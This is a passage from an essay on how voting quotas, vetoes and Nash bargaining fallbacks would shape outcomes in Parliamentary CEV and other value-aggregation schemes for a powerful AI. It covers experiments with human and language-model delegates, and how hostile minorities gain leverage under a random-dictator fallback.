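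Forbidding delegates to bind themselves might not prevent commitments. Miettinen and Vanberg note that one classic way to make a commitment is to send a representative who may accept only certain terms, and a delegate that faithfully represents a stubborn person is close to being such a representative.

### Majority and unanimity in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, with the sum shrinking by a tenth after each failed round. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity, partly because three people are less likely to agree than two. But the students were also harder to please under unanimity, where 64% refused the share that the theory predicts they should accept, compared with 48% under majority rule. The few whose refusals counted under unanimity had turned down 28% on average and were then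 offered 32% of a smaller sum, so they gained very little.

A rigid order of proposals and votes might have caused some of that delay. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) removed that order in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*. They had 105 people in Vienna play 420 games in groups of three, with €30 to divide at the start of each game. Anyone could propose or accept a division at any time, and the money shrank by 10% every ten seconds.

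| | Majority | Unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games that ran past the first ten seconds | 25% | 46% |
| Surplus lost to delay | 4% | 15% |
| Equal three-way splits | 14% | 90% |
| Agreements that left one person with nothing | 72% | under 1% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority reduced the average person's payoff from 32% of the original sum to about 28%, but it almost eliminated the risk of getting nothing. Under majority rule, that risk grew as people learned the game, and by the last round of play 84% of agreements left someone with nothing.

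Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, but the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in them. Buchanan and Tullock had thought that requiring unanimity would make bargaining much harder for larger groups. Laboratory groups are tiny compared with humanity, so this is weak evidence against the explosive delays in the table above.

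Delaying agreement can also be worthwhile. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) studies bargaining over a surplus whose size isn't fixed. Under majority rule, the members of a majority may settle too early because they could be excluded from a better deal later. Unanimity removes that risk, and the paper's experiment supported the prediction that it can be more efficient. A parliament deciding what to do with a powerful AI might be in the same position if its options keep improving.

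### Vetoes among language models

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) tested the two quotas on three copies of one language model. Each copy represented a group and tried to maximise that group's payoff. One copy chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a known fallback payoff.

In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Only one of the eight possible plans in each game was a compromise that helped every group. The other two representatives could make counteroffers before the final offer. Ali ran each game twice under each rule, with and without showing the proposer the messages that came with the counteroffers, for a total of 24 final votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left one group below its fallback. Under unanimity,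 two passed, and both helped all three groups.

The 15 harmful deals would all have failed if they had needed three votes. But the veto seldom led to a better deal, mainly because the representatives rarely suggested one. Under unanimity, the other representatives didn't name the compromise in any of their 24 counteroffers, and the proposer put it to a final vote only twice.

Ali then simplified the game to four plans and used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, under unanimity only. The group that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first request another. One game looked like this:

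| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Plan nobody raised | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting group's representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Because the proposer was greedy, its own group got 16 points less than the 57 it would have received under the last plan, which would also have left the other groups better off.

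Across 60 such games, the threatened group always asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended in one. Ali also ran each game with a second copy of the proposer and showed it how many groups each plan would benefit. Both copies had the same reminder that an offer needed three votes. With the counts, 31 games ended in a plan that helped everyone. Across both versions, voters passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened group vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it.

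The veto reliably prevented losses, but it didn't let the threatened group propose a better plan. A minority in that position can keep what it has and still miss most of what it could gain. Even 31 out of 60 is about what a proposer would achieve by picking plans at random, since two of the four helped everyone. Putting the threatened group's request to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games, although Ali didn't test that rule.

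These were small games with known payoffs, a short menu and one final offer. The same model played every role, voters saw exactly how the offer compared with their fallback, and the counts were tested in binding votes on only one model. Both models date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best of late 2026. A stronger proposer would presumably notice that only the 51-point and 57-point plans could pass, and offer the 57-point plan. Under majority rule, the same skill would lead it to the plan that gives it 77 points and leaves another group nine points worse off.

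### Who holds a veto, and over what

Unanimity gives everyone a veto over everything. It protects people whom no designer thought to list, including a single person whom everyone else dislikes. It also lets any fanatic block a plan that the rest of humanity wants. *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) argues that a universal right of consent is impossible, because people are unavoidably vulnerable to one another's authority. If one person refuses a change and another refuses to go on without it, one of them has to live with an outcome they didn't accept.

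Giving vetoes only to named groups reduces the number of people who can hold out, but it makes each veto far more valuable. Suppose five delegates divide a surplus with a quota of three, and one of them also has a veto. Solving the Baron–Ferejohn model for this case gives the veto holder an expected 58% of the surplus when the discount factor d is 0.9 and 93% when it is 0.99, compared with 20% without the veto. The other four expect about 11% each at d = 0.9 and 2% at d = 0.99. Miller and Vanberg report that in experiments by Kagel and colleagues, a single veto player in a group of three also got a larger share, and agreement took longer.

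Giving vetoes to a list of named groups protects those groups partly by making everyone else worse off. Every group would have a reason to demand a place on the list, and small or newly formed groups could easily be left off. A group's veto also doesn't protect a dissenting member whom the group's own delegate is willing to sacrifice.

A veto limited to certain issues avoids much of this. Buchanan and Tullock recommend near-unanimity for decisions that alter people's basic human or property rights, and lower thresholds for most other decisions. Piazolo notes that the Council of the European Union already uses different voting rules for different policy areas.

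In the original five-person example, each person owned 10 units and an agreement would create 30 more. Suppose three votes are enough to divide the new units, but nobody can take a person's original 10 without that person's consent. The proposer gives two partners 6 units each and keeps 18, so the five end with 28, 16, 16, 10 and 10. The two people left out still gain nothing, but nobody loses anything. They can't block the deal to demand more, because it doesn't touch what they own.

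This arrangement depends on someone deciding which plans affect whose rights. A fanatic could claim that tolerating heretics violates their own rights, and a majority that controlled the list of protected issues could shorten it. Changing the list would therefore have to require the consent of the people it protects. The veto works best when delegates can remove the offending part of a plan and pass the rest. In Parliamentary CEV, a single plan covers everything, so vetoing one clause would block the whole plan, and whoever held the veto could demand almost anything in return for letting the plan through.

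## The fallback when everyone must consent

A veto guarantees a group only what it would have if the talks failed, so under unanimity the choice of fallback largely determines who gets hurt. In the five-person example, D and E would accept a plan that took half of what they owned if the fallback were bad enough.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the standard theory of how parties share gains when all of them must agree. Among the plans that leave nobody below the fallback, it picks the one with the largest product of the parties' gains over the fallback. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so everyone gains something whenever that is possible.

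*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the four conditions that only this solution meets:

- **Pareto optimality:** no Pareto improvement on the chosen plan is possible.
- **Symmetry:** parties in identical positions get the same.
- **Invariance to scale:** multiplying one party's utilities by 1.5, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the plan. Adding up Ann's and Ben's utilities failed this test.
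- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if the parties lose some options that they weren't going to choose, and the fallback stays the same, they choose the same plan as before.

The last condition is the most disputed, because a party that could have gained a lot may reasonably expect more than one that could not. The main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, drops this condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the two solutions when one party's utility equals its share of a pie and the other's equals the square root of its share. The second party dislikes risk, because its first slices matter far more to it than later ones. It gets a third of the pie under Nash's solution and 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. A poor minority bargaining with a rich majority is probably in the second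 party's position. But both solutions measure gains from the fallback, so neither can correct for a bad fallback.

Suppose a majority and a minority have one delegate each, with equal weight. They can move utility between them freely, and their utilities add up to 10 under any plan that wastes nothing. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the two sides split the surplus evenly:

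| Fallback (majority, minority) | Surplus | Majority ends with | Minority ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 0, −20 | 30 | 15 | −5 |

If the minority has 0 today, the deal in the last row expropriates it with its consent. It accepts −5 because the alternative is −20. Each further unit that the minority would lose if the talks failed lowers its payoff in the deal by half a unit. If a procedure doesn't limit how bad the fallback can be, the harm can therefore be unbounded even though everyone has a veto. A rule against outcomes below 0 would prevent the loss, but the majority would then take all 10 units.

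### Giving small groups their weight

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's solution to the problem that the moral parliament was meant to solve. The parties are moral theories. The method raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory, then multiplies the results. For groups of people, the exponent could be each group's share of the population. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, each with half the weight, doesn't change the outcome, so a group couldn't gain by sending two delegates instead of one.

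This method can treat minorities well. Suppose each of two theories assigns 1 to its own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite, and 0.7 to a compromise. If both assign 0 to the fallback, the method chooses the compromise whenever each theory has between 30% and 70% of the weight. A 30% minority therefore gets 70% of the value of its favourite option, whereas a majority vote could have left it with nothing.

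The result depends on which decisions the parties settle together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend a charitable budget on homeless people or on preventing human extinction. She divides her confidence equally between two theories that conflict on both decisions. One gives more weight to the killing and the other to the budget. If Jenny settles both decisions at once, she follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight, and each scores 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she applies the method to each decision separately, with the theories' worst outcomes as the fallback, she should toss a coin both times, and each theory's expected score is 0. They count this against the method because there is no natural rule for which decisions belong together. A minority that cares intensely about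 one issue would want all the decisions negotiated together.

The method also treats a gamble as equivalent to a compromise if every party expects the same utility from both. For example, it treats tossing a weighted coin for a whole charitable budget as equivalent to splitting the budget between two causes. A group can therefore consent to such a gamble and still end up with nothing, as with the earlier plan to ruin one person picked at random.

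Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that adding up the theories' values, after rescaling them, works better than bargaining. They think the strongest argument for bargaining is that it better resists fanaticism, in which a theory that a person almost certainly rejects determines their choice because the stakes are enormous under that theory. But even this resistance depends on the fallback. Suppose 99 people prefer plan X to plan Y by 1 unit, and one person prefers Y to X by 1 unit. If failed talks would be no worse than X for the one person but 100 units worse than Y for everyone else, the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive selects Y. Choosing X instead would increase each of the 99 people's gains over the fallback by only 1%, while the other person would gain nothing over the fallback.

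### Candidate fallbacks

Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a fallback therefore has to be chosen, and they find no uniquely compelling choice. Designers of an AI that simulates talks between delegates would face much the same problem.

| Fallback | Whom it favours | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
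| The present world | People who are well off or want no change | It protects unjust holdings |
| The future without this AI | People who would do well anyway | The sick and the weak have to accept poor terms |
| The worst that others could force on each party | People who are hard to hurt | Almost any plan counts as an improvement |
| Nobody exists | People who want humanity gone | One such person can block every plan |

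The fallback could be the future without the AI, since that is what the project would actually replace, but somebody would have to predict it. Under this fallback, a dying person who needs the AI to find a cure gains from nearly any deal and so has little bargaining power. And if one country would otherwise have conquered its neighbours, the neighbours must make concessions to avoid being conquered.

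The third option uses the maximin payoff, the most that a party can secure for itself whatever everyone else does. For a firm negotiating with another firm, that might be what it gets by walking away. For one person against eight billion others, it is the best life that person could secure if everyone else were trying to make it as bad as possible. Nearly any outcome is better than that, so delegates would agree easily, but their consent would protect them from very little.

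A similar fallback gives each party the worst outcome on the menu. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally. Two utilitarian views rate the four applications like this:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
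| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, since both views rank another application higher. Without the rat experiments, the fallback is 10 for the first view and 0 for the second, and if the two views have equal weight, Nash's solution picks the disease project. Adding the rat experiments lowers the first view's fallback from 10 to −50, and the solution switches to the cash transfers. Adding an option that is terrible for animals therefore reduces the outcome for the first view, which cares about animals, from 15 to 10.

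Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the worst outcome only among options that no other option beats for everyone. That would rule out the rat experiments, but not cruelty that somebody wants. If a fanatic's favourite plan is to torture heretics, every other plan is worse for the fanatic, so the torture remains an option and sets the heretics' fallback.

A fallback of non-existence avoids fates worse than death, but it lets a person who wants everyone dead veto any plan in which people live. One proposed repair finds the best outcome for each group that leaves out one person, then sets everyone's fallback to the lowest payoff they would get in any of those outcomes. Suppose n selfish people want only to exist, and one psychopath wants as few people as possible to exist. Without the psychopath, all n would live, so the psychopath's fallback is a world with n people in it. Each selfish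 person's fallback is 0, because nobody else in the group wants them to exist. Nash's solution then lets each selfish person live with probability n/(n + 1). With eight billion selfish people, about one would die on average. This is far better than letting the psychopath veto humanity's existence, but it still rewards the psychopath for wanting people dead.

In the discussion under *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), a member of a team that had built Nash bargaining into a moral parliament reported that the results were very sensitive to the default. The team was dividing a charitable budget between worldviews. At first, the default gave each worldview its own share to spend as it liked. Most causes suited one worldview much better than the others, so no joint plan beat this default for everyone. A neutral default of zero produced compromises, but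 many worldviews would have preferred their own share.

The same commenter gave an example with two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with local matters. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. B has the larger product, 24 against 20. But the worst possible world is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first worldview and only 2 below it for the second. Measured from there, the products are 10,002 × 12 for A and 10,004 × 8 for B, so A wins. The result goes against the first worldview because the worst possible world is so much worse by its standards.

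### When the parties can make threats

So far, the fallback has been fixed before the talks begin, but in 1953 Nash extended the theory to parties that choose it. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments make up the fallback. In the example where utilities add up to 10, the majority ends with 5 plus half the difference between its own fallback and the minority's. A side therefore gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself. If the majority could give up 1 unit to inflict a loss of 20, the fallback would be −1 for the majority and −20 for the minority, and the deal would give the majority 14.5 and the minority −4.5. Neither side carries out its threat, but each has reason to develop better ways of hurting the other.

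One attempt at a threat-resistant alternative is called the ROSE value. In its simplest version, one side chooses an action and the other can only offer money. Suppose a majority has three possible actions, with these values in money:

| Majority's action | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | 30 | 40 |
| Majority's own favourite | 40 | 10 |
| Attack | 35 | −60 |

Under Nash's variable threats, the majority threatens to attack. The two sides agree on the action with the highest total, and the minority pays the majority until the majority has 82.5 and the minority has −12.5. Under the ROSE value, a threat has no effect unless the majority would want to carry it out for its own sake. Left alone, the majority would choose its favourite action and get 40, so the minority pays it 10 units, or perhaps slightly more, to choose the action with the highest total. The majority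 ends with 40 and the minority with 30. This deal would be the same if the attack harmed the minority by 600 units instead of 60.

This protects the minority from extortion, but not from a majority that enjoys attacking it. If the majority valued attacking at 45, the minority would have to give up 5 more. If the majority valued it at 1,000, the attack would have the highest total of the three, and the majority would carry it out. The ROSE value's designer proved that it is the only solution meeting certain natural conditions in this simple case, but is less certain about the version in which both sides can act, or about larger groups. Some conditional threats also still benefit the side that makes them.

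In a simulated parliament, delegates could make threats only if the rules let them influence the fallback. But the groups they represent could still influence it beforehand, by building weapons or spoiling resources while the designers were deciding what to count as the world without the AI. Fixing the fallback at a past date would remove that incentive, but it would also protect whatever people held on that date.

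### Could everyone consent to anything?

Although a group with enough to fear will consent to almost anything, some people may reject every proposal. One proposed repair to parliamentary CEV would let delegates choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, while keeping a lottery as the fallback for their bargaining. Cederborg replies in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the delegates would have no options, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did, including nothing, would leave someone worse off.

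The argument works with just two people. A fanatic believes that any AI powerful enough to settle humanity's fate has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty. A heretic would rather have no AI than be punished. If the AI punishes the heretic, the heretic is worse off than with no AI, and if it doesn't, the fanatic is worse off. No option satisfies both, however clever the AI is and however many options it has.

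A commenter answered with a counterexample. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is the number of cakes the fanatic gets, plus the torture the heretics suffer, minus the number of cakes the heretics get. If the fanatic takes eleven of the new cakes and each heretic takes one, nobody is tortured, each heretic gains 1, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2.

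The commenter granted that this division isn't especially fair. Nash's solution would choose the same one with the present world as the fallback. If the fanatic didn't mind heretics having cake, all ten people would get two each. Hostility raises the fanatic's share from two cakes to eleven and halves everyone else's, because each cake for a heretic now requires another one for the fanatic. So even where consent is possible, the people who resent others' happiness get the largest share.

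Cederborg's main reply was that no amount of cake would win over the fanatic in the original argument. The fanatic judges an AI that spares heretics the way people judge a murderer, who remains a murderer whatever good he does later. Many people have similar moral reactions to other things, and among billions, one person who reacts this way about punishment would be enough to block unanimous consent.

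The commenter suggested that the fanatic's view might not survive idealisation. Alternatively, the delegates could perhaps build an AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to, or many weaker AIs that would not settle humanity's fate. Cederborg answered that building those successors would itself settle humanity's fate, and that one fanatic whose values survived idealisation would be enough to cause the problem. At that stage the commenter put the chance that such objections rule out every Pareto improvement at about 20%.

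Later the commenter accepted that the argument held for the original baseline and suggested a new one, a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. The fanatic could no longer object to the AI's existence, since it would exist either way. Cederborg then imagined a second fanatic, who thinks an AI is in charge only once it acts, so every action is still worse than the baseline. The commenter found this fanatic less convincing, but agreed that people who want others to suffer make it very likely that no Pareto improvement exists. The discussion moved on to whether an AI should ignore such wishes.

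Taken literally, Cederborg's claim is hard to refute, because doing so would require showing that no such pair exists among eight billion people. It is less secure if plans can include lotteries. Suppose the heretic would gain 10 from an AI that left everyone in peace and lose 1,000 from being punished, while the fanatic would lose 1 from the peaceful AI and gain 200 from the punishment. A plan that has a 0.7% chance of punishment and otherwise leaves everyone in peace gives the heretic an expected gain of about 2.9 and the fanatic one of about 0.4. Both would consent, though a fanatic who also objected to any AI that might spare the heretic would still refuse. But the heretic would then face a risk of punishment that nobody should have to take. Cederborg similarly warns that loosening the rules until some plans qualify would let the fanatics who can only just be bribed determine the outcome.

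### The Tyranny of the Loser

If no Pareto improvement exists, a designer might accept small losses for a few people in return for large gains for everyone else. Cheung, Mariotti and Veneziani (2024), in *The Hard Problem and the Tyranny of the Loser*, show that even this trade conflicts with a condition that many people would find fair. They study "Hard Problems", in which every alternative to the status quo helps some people, the Winners, and hurts others, the Losers. Climate policy is their main example, since people alive now would bear costs for which future generations can't compensate them.

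Expansion Solidarity is a condition on how a rule responds to new options. If the new options include a Pareto improvement on every efficient alternative to the status quo, nobody should end up worse off than they would have been without them. A cleaner technology, for example, shouldn't be a reason to demand a bigger sacrifice from anyone. By the theorem, the only rule that satisfies this condition in all Hard Problems is to keep the status quo every time. A single Loser can therefore block any change, however small the loss and however many people would benefit.

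To see why, suppose a Loser can give up as much as 100 units, each of which gives a Winner 1 unit, and a rule makes the Loser give up 50. In a poorer set of options, the Loser can give up at most 10 units, and the Winner gets only half a unit for each. Every efficient alternative to the status quo in the poorer set has a better counterpart in the richer one, so moving from the poorer set to the richer one must not hurt anybody. But the move does hurt the Loser, who gives up at most 10 units in the poorer set and 50 in the richer one. The same argument rules out any sacrifice, however small, because there is always a poorer set with a smaller maximum loss.

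The theorem assumes that the status quo is efficient, that there is at least one other efficient option and at least one inefficient option, and that the parties can mix options, for instance by lottery. Cheung and colleagues prove the same result for cases where different alternatives hurt different people. The result holds whether or not utilities can be compared between people. So if Cederborg is right that no Pareto improvement exists, an AI that followed Expansion Solidarity with inaction as the status quo could never act.

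Expansion Solidarity is the weak point, because it forbids asking more of people when their sacrifice starts to do more good. Most people would accept that a rich country should give more to famine relief once each dollar saves ten times as many lives, even if that leaves the country poorer than the old programme would have. But anyone who rejects the condition for that reason has to accept that some people may lose without their consent, and then needs another way to limit their losses.

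### Adding and averaging instead

Bargaining still compares well with some alternatives. When an AI adds up utilities after rescaling them to the same variance, the single-minded voter described earlier, who cares about exactly one option, can overrule everyone else. Nash's solution treats this voter much more sensibly. Suppose 100 other people rank the voter's option last, and the fallback is worthless to the voter and halfway between the best and worst outcomes for everyone else. Nash's solution then gives the voter's option a probability of 0.5/101, or about half a percent. The others would still face a small risk of something they may find horrible, because otherwise the voter would gain nothing.

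Averaging fails minorities in a different way. One project asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do when it must hit somebody, and researchers then proposed describing each person's answers as a list of weights on features of the victims and averaging the lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for a majority and a minority that are each unanimous. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the car follows the average arrow. The minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases as the angle between the two groups' arrows grows. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of these cases if the arrows are at right angles, and about 12.5% if they are 150 degrees apart. If people can misreport their preferences, the majority can exaggerate just enough to cancel out whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues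 prove that whenever this contest settles into a stable pair of fixed reports, the majority wins every disputed case.

There is also some evidence that people find Nash's kind of compromise fairer than a sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, and another by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum, and the second the larger product. Across the main scenarios in which the two methods disagreed, 54% of answers favoured the product, 17% favoured the sum, and the rest went to a third proposal that neither method favoured. When participants also saw charts of the proposals, between 67% and 76% of answers favoured the product, even when the only chart was designed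 to make the larger sum easy to see.

The participants also preferred the product to a rule that helps only the worst-off group, and to sums that penalize inequality. But they were judging other people's gains, and every group had the same fallback. They might have judged the product differently if one group had accepted its terms under threat.

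## A random dictator as the fallback

Delegates in Parliamentary CEV expect that if they fail to agree, a lottery will give each of them an equal chance of deciding everything. This fallback is meant to protect minorities, and it often would, but it also gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants other people to suffer.

### How the lottery rewards compromise

Bostrom (2009) proposed the lottery in *Moral uncertainty* to stop a bloc with just over half the votes from having absolute power. Newberry and Ord call their version proportional chances voting. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and promise to support a compromise. Each then votes for one option, expecting the winner to be drawn at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this.

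Suppose 70 delegates favour plan X, 30 favour plan Y, and somebody proposes a compromise, Z.

| | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected value of the draw without a deal | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In an ordinary vote, the 70 would choose X and the 30 would get nothing. But when delegates expect one ballot to be drawn at random, the 70 prefer a certain 0.8 to a 70% chance of 1, so all 100 vote for Z, and Z wins. The method resists the tyranny of the majority because even a large majority has to consider the ballots it doesn't control.

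The method gives the same odds as drawing one ballot from a box, so it resembles a known procedure called "random dictator". Newberry and Ord think that name is misleading because the winning ballot may be for a compromise. But the name does fit the fallback, because without a deal every delegate votes for its own favourite, and whoever wins the draw gets their way completely.

The protection works only if delegates have something to trade. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the method, imagines a single decision between two options. Slightly more than half the delegates mildly prefer the first, and the rest think it vastly worse than the second. No compromise is available, so everyone votes for their favourite. The first option is certain to win, although the minority's delegates thought they had nearly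 an even chance. A vote that covers the whole future, as in Parliamentary CEV, would give delegates far more to trade.

### What a hostile group can demand

Newberry and Ord expect the parties to make concessions until nobody would strongly want to avoid any ballot in the draw. But the ballot people most want to avoid may belong to someone who wants to torture them.

Suppose A, B, C and D share a favourite plan worth 1 to each of them, where 0 is the value of having no future at all. E is a sadist whose favourite plan is worth −4 to each of the others. The draw is then worth 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × (−4) = 0 to each of the four. They would accept any deal worth more than 0, including one that gave E nearly everything.

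More generally, let p be the share of delegates who want an outcome worth −H to everyone else, and let everyone else's best outcome be worth 1. The draw gives the others an expected value of

(1 − p) − pH = 1 − p(1 + H).

They will accept any deal at least that good.

| Hostile share, p | Harm, H | Value of the draw to the others | What the hostile group can demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.899 | About a tenth of the others' value |
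| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | Everything |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | −9.001 | Everything, plus some suffering |
| 1,000 people in 8 billion | 1 billion | About −124 | Everything, plus a great deal of suffering |

The hostile group can demand everything once p exceeds 1/(1 + H). Beyond that point, the others would accept a future worse than none. As H grows, the worst deal they would accept gets worse without limit, so the procedure permits unbounded harm. Of two equally large groups, the one that wants to do more harm can demand more.

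### Cederborg's fanatics

Cederborg described the problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The thought experiment assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem does not come from errors in reading people's values. The fanatics, who regard everyone else as a heretic, would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser punishment.

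The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless most of the heretics' delegates join them in voting for the lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment carry a real risk. If most heretics would rather suffer the lesser punishment than run that risk, their delegates agree to vote for it.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. This counts as lesser only because a clever enough AI could think of something far worse. The extreme worst case also makes the heretics seem to mind other bad outcomes less than they do. If a heretic's scale runs from −1,000,000 to 1, an outcome of −100 is 99.99% of the way to the top, so the heretic looks almost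 indifferent between that outcome and the best one.

The hidden step in the voting makes this worse. Nobody holds the draw, so the fanatics could never have won if the heretics had all voted for one plan of their own. But the heretics' delegates, trying to avoid the risk that the fanatics would win the draw, have promised their votes to the lesser punishment, so it wins the count and the AI carries it out for certain.

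Yudkowsky's 2023 note on the Arbital entry illustrates the objection with a group of "trolls" who make up 1% of the population and can do 100 units of harm with resources that would produce at most 1 unit of good. They can demand that all resources be used their way in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. The note adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including Yudkowsky, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

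### The most they can demand and what they might get

The trolls can demand everything, but they won't necessarily get it. They would probably lose the draw, so they want to avoid it too, which gives the others some bargaining power.

If the trolls can be bought off, a deal gives them a share s of the world's resources to use harmlessly, and the others keep 1 − s. A simple model assumes that owning everything would please the trolls as much as being dictator, and that they get nothing if somebody else wins the draw. The draw is then worth p to them, so they will accept any share above p. The others will concede up to p(1 + H), or everything if that is more than 1. The Nash bargaining solution lies between these limits, at a point that depends on how it weights the two sides.

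| Trolls' share of resources, with H = 100 | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least they would accept | 0.1% | 1% |
| Nash solution, equal weight for each person | 0.11% | 2% |
| Nash solution, equal weight for each side | 5.1% | 51% |
| Most the others would concede | 10.1% | 100% |

The right weighting isn't obvious. A commenter in the same online discussion first argued for weighting each side equally, because the draw already reflects how many delegates each side has, but then noticed that multiplying all the delegates' gains automatically gives a larger side more weight. In Parliamentary CEV everyone has a delegate, so Nash's solution would give the 1% of trolls only 2% of the resources. Yudkowsky's note describes the top of the range.

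That is reassuring only if H is moderate. With equal weight for each person, the trolls' share is p(1 + pH), which also grows with H, so a group of 1% would get everything at H = 9,900. Real negotiations also might not follow Nash's formula, particularly if one side can commit to refusing anything less than its maximum.

Cederborg's fanatics are harder to satisfy because they want punishment rather than resources. Suppose their satisfaction rises with the square root of the heretics' loss, so that a punishment a hundredth as severe as the worst gives them a tenth of the maximum satisfaction. If they make up 1% of the population, the random draw is worth 1% of the maximum satisfaction to them, so they will accept a punishment one ten-thousandth as severe.

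| Heretics' loss in the deal, with p = 1% | H = 100 | H = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least the fanatics would accept | 0.01 | 100 |
| Nash solution, equal weight for each person | 0.02 | 186 |
| Most the heretics would accept | 1.01 | 10,000 |

Here the harm to the heretics is unbounded wherever in the range the parties settle. Even under the best deal the fanatics would accept, the heretics' loss grows in proportion to the worst the AI could do.

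The heretics would be safer if the fanatics were less willing to compromise. If the fanatics' satisfaction rose in strict proportion to the heretics' loss, no deal could make both sides better off than the random draw. The fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment, the heretics could vote for their own plan, and the fanatics would lose the vote.

### How likely is this?

Idealisation might remove all such desires, but this is easier to see for those that rest on factual errors. Someone who wants heretics punished because a god commands it would lose that reason on learning that the god doesn't exist or commands no such thing. But someone who simply believes that heretics deserve to suffer has no factual error to correct. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* disputes the idea that dictators and scammers reflect so badly that their idealised values would be worse than those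 of a random non-human mammal. That comparison sets a low standard, and the essay allows that people might diverge radically as they reflect.

Reflection would also have to work on nearly everybody. Suppose 1% of people start out as fanatics and reflection changes the minds of all but one in a thousand. That leaves 80,000 fanatics among eight billion people, and they could demand everything at H = 99,999. It seems plausible that reflection would remove most cruel wishes, but much less plausible that a designer could count on it to remove them all.

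The size of H matters just as much. One way to estimate it is to ask whether someone would prefer no future to a gamble with a 99% chance of the best possible future and a 1% chance of the worst thing a superintelligence could do to them. Anyone who would refuse the gamble has an H above 99. Many people probably would, though intuitions about outcomes so far outside human experience are hard to trust. A superintelligence might also create joys as intense as its torments, perhaps by redesigning minds. H would then be 1, and a group of 1% could demand only 2% of the others' value. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person, H is finite but could still be enormous.

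The formula probably overstates the value of the draw, because it assumes that all the non-fanatics want the same future. Most people would presumably rather be dictator than live under a stranger. Suppose a future chosen by an ordinary stranger is worth only 0.05 to everyone else. With H = 100, a hostile group of 0.1% then lowers the value of the draw to about −0.05 and can demand everything. The draw may also have no definite value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who consider a random dictator as one fallback for moral theories, note that its value is undefined if a theory ranks several options joint first and other theories care which of them is chosen. A dictator who didn't care what happened to everyone else would create this problem.

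The argument also depends on delegates acting as though the draw were real. Newberry and Ord say that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but that the designer of an imaginary one can stipulate their ignorance. Such ignorance fits awkwardly with CEV, whose idealised people are supposed to know everything the AI knows. A designer could instead instruct the delegates to bargain as if there were a draw, whatever they believed. If the delegates ignored the instruction, both the fanatics and every harmless minority would lose their leverage.

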